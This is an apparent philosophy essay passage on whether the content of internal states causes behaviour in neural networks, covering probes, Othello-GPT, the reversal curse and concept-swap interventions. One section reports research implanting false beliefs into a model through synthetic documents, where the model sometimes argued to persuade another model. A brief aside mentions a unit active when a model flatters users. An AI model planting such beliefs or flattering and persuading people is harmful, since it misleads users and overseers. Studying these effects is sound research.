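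He added in *Mental Events* (1970) that every mental event is also a physical event, and that one event causes another however people describe them. If a storm destroys a bridge, and a newspaper reports the storm on page five, then the event reported on page five destroyed the bridge. Likewise, if K is a judgement that the coin is copper, a judgement moved the arm. (Davidson himself would not have credited the sorter with judgements, since he thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs.)

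A storm reported in a newspaper can destroy a bridge, but not because the newspaper reported it. Jaegwon Kim and others similarly objected that Davidson shows only that an event with content is a cause, not that its content matters to what it causes. Davidson replied in 1993 that an event has the same effects however it is described. He also held that two events can't differ mentally without differing physically, and concluded that mental differences can matter to what happens. This is a weak guarantee, because the physical difference might not affect the behaviour.

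### Dretske: why K is connected to the arm

Dretske's own answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), is to distinguish two kinds of cause. When a room gets cold and the heating comes on, the drop in temperature is the *triggering cause*, which starts the process. The electrician who connected the thermostat to the boiler is a *structuring cause*, which explains why a drop in temperature turns on the heating. On his view, content explains behaviour as a structuring cause. K's activation values explain why the arm is moving now, while K's relation to copper explains why K moves the arm to the copper bin.

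A simple learning rule illustrates this. Suppose the engineers freeze the earlier layers, so that K already occurs for 95 of 100 copper coins and for none of 100 nickel ones. They then train only the weight *w* that connects K to the copper bin. For each coin, the rule changes *w* by

Δw = η(t − y)a,

where *t* is the correct output (1 for copper, 0 for anything else), *y* is the actual output, *a* is K's activation and η sets the size of the step. Let η be 0.1, let *y* start at 0.5 for every coin, and let *a* be 1 when K occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Each copper coin that produces K then adds 0.05 to *w*, and the nickel coins add nothing. If the algorithm adds up the changes before applying them, *w* rises by 4.75. Another unit that is active for 50 copper coins and 50 nickel ones gains 2.5 and loses 2.5, so its weight doesn't change. K comes to control the arm, and the other unit doesn't,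 because K correlates with copper.

In ordinary training, the algorithm adjusts the earlier layers while it adjusts their connections to the output, so the copper detector isn't finished before it starts to affect the output. Dretske's explanation can still apply at each step. A state that correlates weakly with copper gains a little influence over the output, and the algorithm then improves the correlation because the state has that influence.

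A more serious difficulty is that K's correlation with copper explains the weight, and a correlation, unlike content, can't be wrong about a coin. On Dretske's 1988 view, K has no content that can be wrong until training gives it the function of indicating copper, and by then the correlation has already led training to set the weight. Dretske can reply that training connected K to the arm because K indicated copper, and that indicating copper thereby became K's function, so the same fact explains both the connection and the content. This also covers mistakes, since K sends a plated coin to the copper bin today because K correlated with copper in the past. However, the explanation concerns only K's history. The swamp sorter, which got the same weights by chance, moves its arm in the same way, and nothing about copper explains why.

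### Causes as what makes the difference

Other philosophers question whether the activation values are the best explanation of the movement. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, the cause is that the triangle is red, not that it is scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. On this view, a cause should include everything that made a difference to the effect and nothing else.

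The exact activations in K's layer are like the scarlet. The coin would have gone to the same bin if they had been slightly different, as long as they still formed one of the patterns that make up K. So the occurrence of K explains the arm's movement better than the full list of activations does, even though the list is enough to predict the movement.

This shows that K causes the movement, but not that K's content does. To test the content in the same way, we would have to keep the activations fixed and change what they mean. Teleosemantics allows this. Depending on how the engineers checked the training coins, K could mean "copper" in one network and perhaps "reddish" in an identical one. Both arms would move in the same way, so content that depends on history makes no difference to the movement.

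If K's content is its causal role within the network, changing the content means changing what K does. Content then passes the test, but perhaps only trivially. Saying that K moves the arm because it has the role of moving the arm is like saying that a pill makes people sleep because it has the power to do so. The explanation is more informative if K's role includes other effects, such as causing the larger network to predict that the coin conducts electricity.

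The result also depends on which effect we want to explain. Suppose we ask why *copper* ends up in the copper bin. On a belt with few plated coins, nearly everything in the bin is copper. In the town full of forgers, K would move the arm in the same way but fill the bin mostly with plated steel. Once K has occurred, its correlation with copper greatly affects whether the movement succeeds, but not how the arm moves. On theories like Shea's, a state has the content that explains success, so content can help explain the outcome without itself causing the arm to move.

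### How a commitment could move anyone

Brandom seems to have a harder problem, because commitments and entitlements are not physical forces. The collector's commitment about her coin's melting point doesn't make her do anything if she has never thought about it. Brandom answers that normative *attitudes* cause behaviour, because people act on the commitments they acknowledge. The collector reaches for her purse because she takes herself to owe the dealer money, and he would complain if she left without paying because he takes her to owe it.

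But an attitude has a content too, here that the collector owes the price of a copper coin, so we can ask again whether the attitude causes the dealer to complain because of that content. If Brandom says that the attitude is a disposition to complain in certain circumstances, he has a cause, but he may no longer have a norm. In *Proceedings of the Workshop on Bob Brandom's Recent Philosophy of Language*, edited by Amoretti, Penco and Pitto (2009), Leonardo Marchettoni argues that if grasping a norm consists in dispositions to behave in certain ways and to adjust one's behaviour when others object, then someone could in principle describe all of this without normative words. Brandom must then either accept that norms reduce to natural facts or stop explaining norms by what people do.

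Marchettoni mentions a possible way to keep Brandom's norms from reducing to facts about one person at a time. The attitudes of everyone in a community could together settle who is committed to what, even if two people with the same dispositions could differ in the statuses they institute. The collector's status could then vary while her dispositions, and so the movement of her hand, stayed the same. In that respect, commitments are like content that depends on history.

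### Steiner: judgements that are not in the head

Most philosophers who think that content depends on a person's surroundings still place its vehicle in the brain. On this view, the collector's judgement that the coin is copper is a neural event, even if what makes it about copper is partly outside her. Pierre Steiner, in the volume edited by Amoretti and colleagues, argues that anyone who accepts Brandom's account should reject this view. He claims that episodes of judging or intending have no vehicles, whether in the brain or in a notebook, but only owners, who are people taking part in a social practice.

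Steiner argues that judging consists in undertaking a commitment, and that a commitment is a social status, like being a mayor or having borrowed a library book. One of two physically identical people could be a mayor while the other isn't. He concludes that nothing inside a person makes up even part of her judgement. Brain events help to cause her skills, such as drawing the right conclusions and correcting other people's bad ones, and others attribute commitments to her on the basis of those skills. If someone couldn't say what follows from a judgement he claimed to have made, a brain scan showing that "there is something in there" wouldn't support his claim.

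This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Raising a hand counts as a vote only because of the meeting's rules, but the vote is still the raising of the hand. Similarly, a neural event might count as the collector's undertaking a commitment because of her place in a social practice. Steiner could reply that other people can see a raised hand, whereas nobody attributes judgements by looking at neurons. But that is a difference in how people find out about votes and judgements, and it doesn't show that a judgement has no vehicle. Brandom's view also seems milder than Steiner's, since he allows internal states to have content.

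If Steiner is right, it is a mistake to look for a judgement in a network, because K could at most help produce the skills that allow us to attribute judgements. If he is wrong, K could be the vehicle of a judgement only if the sorter, or something it belonged to, could undertake commitments. Experiments can establish what K carries information about and what K does, but they can't settle that question.

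### What a probe can find

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on a network's activations while leaving the network unchanged. To test whether a layer distinguishes copper coins from others, they record its activations for many photographs of coins whose metal they know. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the coin as copper if the sum is high enough. The engineers adjust the weights until the probe is accurate, then test it on new photographs. If it is still accurate, the layer carries information about which coins are copper, in the undemanding sense.

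A probe's success alone doesn't show that the network uses the information. A probe might also recover each coin's position on the belt, even if no later unit responds to position. A powerful probe may itself compute a fact that the layer contains only in scrambled form. Engineers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Probes can also detect the wrong property. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones in language models. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They may have learned to detect a property that usually goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

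Engineers can test whether the network uses a state by changing its activations while the network is running. If they suppress K while a copper coin is under the camera and the arm sends the coin to the other bin, K was helping to cause the original movement. But damaging almost any part of a machine will affect its output, so this result does not show that K's content mattered. A better test is to change the state from one supposed content to another and check whether behaviour changes as the new content would lead us to expect.

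### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a board game for two players, one with black discs and one with white. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "D3, C5" to predict a legal next move. The model had eight layers, random initial weights and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square on which players can place a disc. It never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules.

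After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That version still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised the games.

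They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that labels every square "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes did better, but were still wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best. On a network with random weights, nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so most of the improvement came from what the model had learned and not from the power of the probe.

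Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. When the probes classified discs as *mine* or *yours*, relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white, their accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, but only one matches a simple pattern in the activations. This is some reason to prefer "that disc is mine" to "that disc is black" as a description of what the model keeps track of. But it is evidence about the format of the information, and a theory of content must still explain why format matters.

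To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe decoded the same board with one disc's colour changed. Suppose a row contains one of my discs, then one of yours, then an empty square. I may play in the empty square because that would trap your disc. If your disc becomes mine, the move traps nothing in that row, so it is legal only if it traps a disc in another direction. If it doesn't, a model that uses the altered state should stop predicting the move, even though the moves in its input haven't changed.

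The researchers changed the activations in several successive layers, because later layers partly undid a change made in only one. They scored each trial by counting errors. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's ten strongest predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 cases with boards that could arise in play, the intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases with boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially striking because those boards can't have appeared in training.

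Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler intervention, adding a multiple of one fixed direction to the activations in each layer:

x′ = x + αd.

Here *x* is the list of activations, *d* is the direction the linear probe found for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the intervention. Changing a disc's colour in this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

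Other things besides the board state guide the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model's intermediate predictions often give the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where linear probes find the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has simpler ways of finding legal moves when few squares are empty. But their intervention still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors. Millière and Buckner cite later research in which the model seems to rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, instead of one consistent procedure for working out the board. The interventions therefore support claims about particular squares better than the claim that the model has a unified picture of the game.

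### Whether the interventions isolate content

These experiments only partly answer the comparison with the soprano. If she sang different words at the same pitch and volume, the glass would still break. In Othello-GPT, the researchers changed "yours" to "mine" and the predictions changed accordingly, so the pattern that carries the information also guides the predictions. But they changed the content by changing its *vehicle*, the network's activations. No intervention inside the network can change the content while keeping the activations the same, so none can show that content has an effect separate from that of the activations.

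Errors provide another test. Suppose a language model reads "The key to the cabinets" and continues with "are" instead of "is". Millière and Buckner propose using a probe to check whether the model's internal state has the value for a plural subject. If it does, and shifting the state to the singular value makes the model write "is", that is some evidence that the model made the error because it misrepresented the subject. Engineers could likewise suppress K when a plated coin is under the camera and see whether the arm then sends the coin to the other bin. But to call K's original response a misrepresentation, they would already need a theory on which K is supposed to indicate copper. Without that theory, they would have shown only that K causes the arm to put plated coins in the copper bin.

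*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended this work to larger models, training seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, though errors rose to between about 3% and 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Models first trained on ordinary text often did worse than those trained only on Othello. Yuan and Søgaard worried that probes can exploit accidental correlations, so they also looked for a simple mapping from one model's activations to another's. They report up to 99% accuracy, even without matched examples to learn from, and regard this as stronger evidence than the original probes that the models learn the layout of the board. The result is good evidence that different models organise the game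 in similar ways, but it doesn't show that any of them uses that organisation to choose a move, which is what the interventions on Othello-GPT tested.

### Reading attitudes off a network

A state can stand for copper without being a judgement that this coin is copper. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should try to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. Knowing that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system doesn't reveal whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And a system that represents that a war has broken out could take this to be true or aim to bring it about.

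Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. The sorter's log might read "Judges, with probability 0.9, that the coin is copper", then "Aims to put the coin in the copper bin". He thinks the interventions on Othello-GPT strengthen the case that it has attitudes to propositions such as "there is a black disc on E4". But each proposition needs its own probe, and researchers must already know when the proposition is true, which is easy in a board game but much harder in ordinary life. Probes also work better for belief-like states than for goals.

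*Sparse autoencoders* avoid some of these limits. These networks learn to re-encode a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to work out what each unit responds to. Chalmers discusses one unit, from a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, that becomes more active when the model receives text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When researchers amplified this activity, the model kept bringing up the bridge. So the unit has both a typical cause and a fitting effect. But other bridges can also activate it, which raises the disjunction problem again, and it seems to correspond to a concept rather than a complete proposition. Another unit is active when the model flatters its user, but as Chalmers notes, a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

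Chalmers also considers the objection that an engineer could, in principle, predict everything a system does from its algorithm alone. He accepts that such predictions will often be better, but thinks they would be hard for people to understand, would miss generalisations and would not explain why the system acted. Two sorters with different weights might both put a coin in the copper bin because they represent it as copper, and a list of either sorter's activations would leave out what they have in common. This argument defends explanations that mention content as useful, and someone who thinks content is causally idle could agree that they are. An economist can likewise usefully group coins and banknotes as money, although they share no physical property that explains what people do with them.

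To avoid disputes about minds, Chalmers recommends looking for *generalised* attitudes, which don't require consciousness or understanding. On this definition, even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal. Brandom could agree that such states exist and are worth finding, but he would deny that finding them amounts to finding judgements.

### Which theories would count this as enough

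In Othello-GPT, researchers found a state that varies with a fact about the board, and when they changed the state, the model behaved as if that fact had changed. The state therefore satisfies both conditions, information and use, on which naturalistic theories have converged. Finding a state with a probe alone does not show that it satisfies both.

Teleosemantics also requires a history of selection, which Othello-GPT's training provides. Tracking the discs helped the model predict legal moves, and training preserved the states that tracked them. On Shea's account, this is close to a complete case for representation, since the state's correspondence to the board explains the model's success. Dretske's 1988 account gives a similar result and adds that the correspondence helps explain why the state guides predictions. His stricter 1981 definition would require that the state never occur without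 the fact it indicates, which a probe with even a small error rate can't establish. For Fodor, researchers would also have to show that the state's responses to the wrong boards depend on its responses to the right ones, and the interventions didn't test this.

Functionalists who identify content with causal role can accept the state's effect on predicted moves as part of that role. But the role is very narrow. The model uses "that disc is mine" to predict legal moves, and the interventions don't show that it can use the same state to conclude "I am winning" or "that disc isn't yours to flip back". Someone who thinks a concept must have many connections with other contents would want to see those connections before calling this state a concept of a disc or of a player.

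On Brandom's view, no further experiment of this kind would be enough by itself, because each one reveals only another reliable response. The results are still informative, because any creature that draws consequences from a claim needs some physical basis for doing so, and an intervention can show whether a network has the states for it. We need a different test to find out whether those states lead to the conclusions that "this is copper" supports, and not just to one fitting output.

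## Test whether the state carries its inferential consequences

In the larger network, which has also learned from text, K can lead to more than a movement of the arm. If K means that the coin is copper, functionalists expect it to produce states whose contents follow from that, such as that the coin conducts electricity, and to suppress states whose contents are incompatible with it, such as that a magnet attracts the coin. Brandom would look for similar abilities in anyone who has mastered the concept, although he doesn't identify its content with them. Both sides can therefore use experiments that trace a state's consequences.

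### Four grades of concept

Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, complains that philosophers have not told cognitive scientists how many different abilities the word "concept" covers. He sorts these abilities into four grades, each presupposing those below it. The stickers in the attic illustrated the first two, since they are only *labels* until someone learns what follows from them and can use them as *descriptions*. The third grade consists of contents that a thinker can use inside a conditional or a negation without endorsing them, and the fourth consists of the concepts that *complex predicates* express.

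To test whether K is more than a label, engineers could find N, the state that nickel coins produce in the same layer. They would then replace K with N while a copper coin is under the camera and put some questions to the network. These are the answers they should get if the two states carry the right consequences:

| Question | With K | With N |
|---|---|---|
| Is the coin metal? | yes | yes |
| Does it conduct electricity? | yes | yes |
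| Does a magnet attract it? | no | yes |
| At what temperature does it melt? | 1084 °C | 1455 °C |

If the arm moves differently but all four answers stay the same, K looks like a label. If all four change, the engineers have probably just damaged the network.

The next grade depends on a distinction between what someone says and the act of saying it. If John reports that a traffic light is red, we can infer from what he said that traffic should stop, but only from the fact that he said it that he has a clear view of the light. Brandom, following Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach, separates the two by putting the sentence into a conditional. Someone who says "If the light is red, traffic should stop" hasn't reported the colour of the light, so the consequence must come from the content alone. Brandom's example of a creature at this grade can understand "If the red light is on, then there is a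 biscuit in the drawer". It doesn't disagree when the light is off, and it doesn't go straight to the drawer regardless of whether the light is on.

The engineers could give the network a similar sentence, "If this coin is copper, it belongs in tray A", while a nickel coin is under the camera. K may well occur as the network processes the word "copper". If the arm then puts the nickel coin in the copper bin, the network can't use K's content without acting on it. To pass, the network has to keep the nickel coin out of tray A and put a copper coin there if one comes next.

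Negation needs its own test, because a network could avoid judging that a coin is copper by not producing K, without representing that the coin is *not* copper. Brandom points out that denying something is an act, whereas negation is part of a content. Someone who says "If this coin isn't copper, the dealer lied" uses a negation without denying anything. The engineers would therefore have to check whether the network can infer what follows if a coin isn't copper.

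A complex predicate is a pattern in a sentence rather than a part of it. "Kant admired Kant" and "Rousseau admired Rousseau" share the pattern "x admires x", which "Kant admired Rousseau" lacks, although all three contain the same verb. The pattern has its own inferences. If someone admires himself, someone admires someone, but the reverse doesn't follow.

An unplated coin is, roughly, one made of the metal that covers it. Suppose the network can represent that coin 5 is made of the metal that covers coin 8. The engineers teach it, with a few examples, that any coin made of the metal that covers that same coin goes to a museum. If the network then learns that coin 9 is made of the metal that covers coin 9, it should send coin 9 to the museum, but it shouldn't send coin 5 there just because coin 5 is made of the metal that covers coin 8. If the metal is copper, K or something like it should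 play a part in both representations. Brandom noted that networks without explicit symbols can't form such concepts in the standard way, by substituting one symbol for another, and he thought computer scientists should ask to what extent these networks can form such concepts at all.

For Brandom, the order of the grades concerns what counts as using a concept, which he calls a normative question. On his view, no psychological experiment could reveal a creature that used conditionals but had no descriptions to put in them. Experiments can still show which of these abilities a system appears to have.

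### Learning what follows from what

In *Inferential Role Semantics for Natural Language* (2017), a University of Waterloo doctoral thesis with Brandom as external examiner, Blouw tried to give a network the inferential roles of sentences directly. He used the SNLI corpus, in which people have labeled pairs of sentences by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. One half of his model turns a premise into a list of numbers, following the sentence's grammatical structure. The other half turns those numbers into a new sentence that is supposed to follow from the premise. Given "Some kids are wrestling on an inflatable raft", which was not one of its training examples, the model could produce several conclusions and then draw further conclusions from those. Blouw also swapped words in a premise to see how the conclusions changed.

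Blouw's results bear on Fodor and Lepore's objection that inferential roles don't combine as meanings should. He argues that the dispute is about how people extend their use of language to new sentences, and that a system can do this by interpolating between familiar examples of correct inferences. He describes the model as a small but important step towards codifying the meanings of the expressions it handles.

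The people who classified the sentence pairs had already decided which sentences followed from which, so the model learned to reproduce their standard and did not need its own. It also produced conclusions only because that was its task. K would have to supply its consequences while the network was doing a different task. Later experiments on language models came closer to testing this.

### The reversal curse

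If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models that learn such a fact in one order can also give it in the other. They invented 30 facts in which a fictitious person's name came before a description, and 30 in which the description came first. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each and trained GPT-3 further on the results. They also included other facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts can be reversed. The largest version of GPT-3 then answered new questions with this accuracy:

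| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model a description that had followed a name in training, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. They also found that GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This second result is more tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knew in which order or orders GPT-4's training text had mentioned each celebrity and parent.

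The same models could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact was in the prompt, but not when they had only learned it in training. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human failure as stark as this one.

A model that fails to give an answer has missed a consequence only if the answer follows from the original statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid reversal of "A is B". "Copper is a metal" doesn't support "a metal is copper", so a model that drew that conclusion would be mistaken. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions that were each intended to fit only one person. The design of the test therefore already relies on the experimenters' own judgement of what follows.

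Later work traced the failure largely to training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports much better performance on reversal tasks when models also train on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model trained only in the forward direction, the weights needed for the reversed answers stay at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to a bias towards the order of the words in training, after experiments designed to rule out a failure to understand inverse relations.

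But a model that answers correctly in both directions may not have one state that explains both answers. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words. This raised accuracy on reversed questions about the fictitious celebrities from almost nothing to 86.4% for one kind of model and 45.0% for another. When the researchers never hid the name that came first in the fact, accuracy fell to 0%. So the models could name Daphne when given the film only if their training had sometimes required them to predict a name like hers from the rest of a sentence.

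Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse and found them far apart. They also trained a linear probe to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse, but it couldn't distinguish this from a step to some other fact. In one kind of model, the probe failed even when the other fact was unrelated, while in the second kind it failed only when the other fact was about the same person. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though they acknowledge that the probe could have missed a nonlinear connection.

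I think this matters more for the claim about K than the original failure does, because a network that stored each answer separately could pass every test of K's consequences without any single state like K producing those answers.

### Implanting a false belief

If bakers baked cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, their ovens might wear out sooner. A researcher who edits one fact in a model should therefore expect other answers to change too. Roi Cohen and colleagues studied these *ripple effects* in 2023, testing whether edited models also gave the answers that simple logical implications of the edit required. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked much further from the edited fact. They implanted 24 falsehoods, including the one about cakes, into a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters and compared three ways of doing it:

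- They wrote a persuasive prompt that stated the falsehood as true.
- They made targeted changes to the weights associated with particular facts.
- They trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the falsehood for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers then gave the model tasks in which the falsehood mattered only indirectly. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the falsehood or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

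Targeted changes to the weights did poorly, often producing one consequence of the falsehood without the others. Prompts and training documents both influenced the indirect tasks, but prompted models often abandoned the falsehood over four rounds of argument with another model. Models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a follow-up that trained models to accept facts stated in their prompts. The falsehoods held up better than with an ordinary prompt but still didn't survive repeated challenges.

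These results should impress anyone who identifies content with causal role, but they don't show that the model inferred the consequences. The artificial documents described a world in which the falsehood was true, including some of its implications. The model could have learned those implications separately, much as Coda-Forno's models seem to have learned each direction of a fact separately. Slocum and colleagues found that variety in the documents was a key reason the falsehoods spread so widely, which fits either explanation.

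The results are weaker on incompatibility. The researchers trained one model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and it used that law to solve physics problems. When they asked it to criticise a text that stated the same law, it correctly called the law false. The two answers can't both be right, and whatever produced one evidently didn't suppress the other.

The researchers also trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. Stricter probes, trained to find any direction that would identify the implanted falsehoods, detected all but the most plausible ones. One such probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This might suggest that the model represents the falsehood as a supposition rather than a judgement, a distinction that matters to Brandom. But the artificial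 documents also contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe was detecting this difference. They also point out that a model could represent a claim differently without disbelieving it.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, come closest to swapping K for N. They worked with Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found a direction in the activations linked to a disposition to produce that word, now or later. They did this by measuring how small changes in the activations affect the model's later output and averaging the effects over a thousand texts. To exchange two concepts, they calculated

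h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *V* contains the directions for the two words, *c* lists how much of each direction *h* contains, and σ swaps the two amounts. If *h* contains 3 units of "France" and 0.5 of "China", *h*′ contains 0.5 of "France" and 3 of "China", and everything else stays the same.

The researchers made this one exchange in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's each time. They then tried 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 exchanges for each. The answer that suited the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101, or about 53%.

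Most of the failures involved concepts that the method had detected only weakly. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or whether their directions for number words miss the state it uses. So although a successful swap is good evidence that a concept has a particular consequence, we can't infer much from a failed one.

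Other prompts required a concept that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state, the answer changed to six. Similar exchanges succeeded in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the models, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers did. This suggests that the model used the animal to find the number, rather than that the direction for "ant" contains a little of the direction for "six".

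So these models have states that are more than labels, at least in causal terms, since changing one state changes several conclusions that depend on it. But the conclusions did not all change together. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and when asked for the word for "hello", it switched from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" was detectable in the activations during all these tasks, so a probe alone wouldn't have shown that only some of the tasks depended on it.

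Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. People show something similar when they speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. The difference makes it harder to decide which state means "Spanish". The exchanged state controls the model's statements about the language, while other states control which language it writes. A functionalist could assign the concept to the exchanged state, to both kinds of state together, or to neither.

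The study also contains a hint of Brandom's distinction between a content and the act of asserting it. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" became prominent in its activations but not in its output. Telling a model to ignore a concept also made that concept more prominent than not mentioning it. Evidently a state can be active without the model asserting anything. But Brandom holds that even entertaining a thought requires the ability to use it in conditionals. A model that keeps "orange" active while copying a sentence has not yet used the thought that something is an orange in a conditional such as "if this is an orange, it contains vitamin C."

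### When a transition is an inference

Someone who hears "salt" may think of pepper without inferring anything, so we need a reason to count K's step to "it conducts electricity" as an inference. *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, contrasts two approaches to this question. Researchers who ask whether a model's written reasoning is *faithful* to the computation behind its answer have mostly studied patterns of input and output. Philosophers have usually also required that a person who infers construe the evidence in a certain way and draw her conclusion *because* of that construal.

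The philosophical condition explains why going from the thought of salt to the thought of pepper isn't an inference, since nobody takes salt to be evidence of pepper. But it may lead to a regress. If the collector must first believe that a coin being copper supports the conclusion that it conducts electricity, she seems to need another inference to get from that belief to the conclusion. Lewis Carroll described this problem in 1895, and it resembles the regress of rules for applying rules. According to the talk, the philosophical tradition may overintellectualise inference.

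A functionalist can try a less demanding test, which doesn't require the network to have a further belief about what supports what. If the network's step from "reddish" to K is an inference, K should fade when the network learns that a magnet attracts the coin, as in the earlier table of three sentences. A mere association would persist. The step should also work for coins the network has never encountered, and in suppositions as well as judgements.

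The step from K to "it brings luck" might pass these tests too. The network might stop predicting luck on learning that the coin is cursed, and it might apply the superstition to new coins. That seems right, because bad inferences are still inferences. But then no test of this kind can distinguish good inferences from bad ones.

Arithmetic gives a clearer view of intermediate steps. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 became prominent in its activations first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. Interventions confirmed that the numbers affected the result at the depths where they became prominent, which makes the order less likely to be a coincidence. The researchers also suppressed the ten most active word directions in Sonnet 4.5 while it solved mathematical problems. Its performance suffered much less when it could write out the steps than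 when it had to answer at once, so the written steps seem to help the model solve the problem in this case.

A pocket calculator also gets from 21 to 42 by doubling, and few people would say that it infers anything. Some functionalists may accept that it infers in a thin sense, but add that the network does more because its steps respond to evidence. Someone who holds the stricter view will say that neither the calculator nor the network takes anything to be evidence. More measurements of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement, since the two sides differ about what the measurements would have to detect.

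### Two readings of one failure

The model described earlier answers correctly when asked which film Daphne Barrington directed, but not when asked who directed that film. Researchers can inspect its answers, activations and the probabilities it assigns to names, and nobody needs to dispute any of them.

A functionalist will say that the causal role of the model's state lacks a step, and will then ask whether that step is essential to the content. If it is, the model never represented that Daphne directed the film, and had only a state that leads from her name to a title. Coda-Forno's evidence of separate entries favours this description. If the step is not essential, the model did represent that Daphne directed the film but can't always retrieve it, like a person who knows the alphabet and stumbles when reciting it backwards. The model's success at reversing facts in its prompt favours this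 description. Either way, the functionalist has described what the state does and doesn't do, without saying that it ought to have done more.

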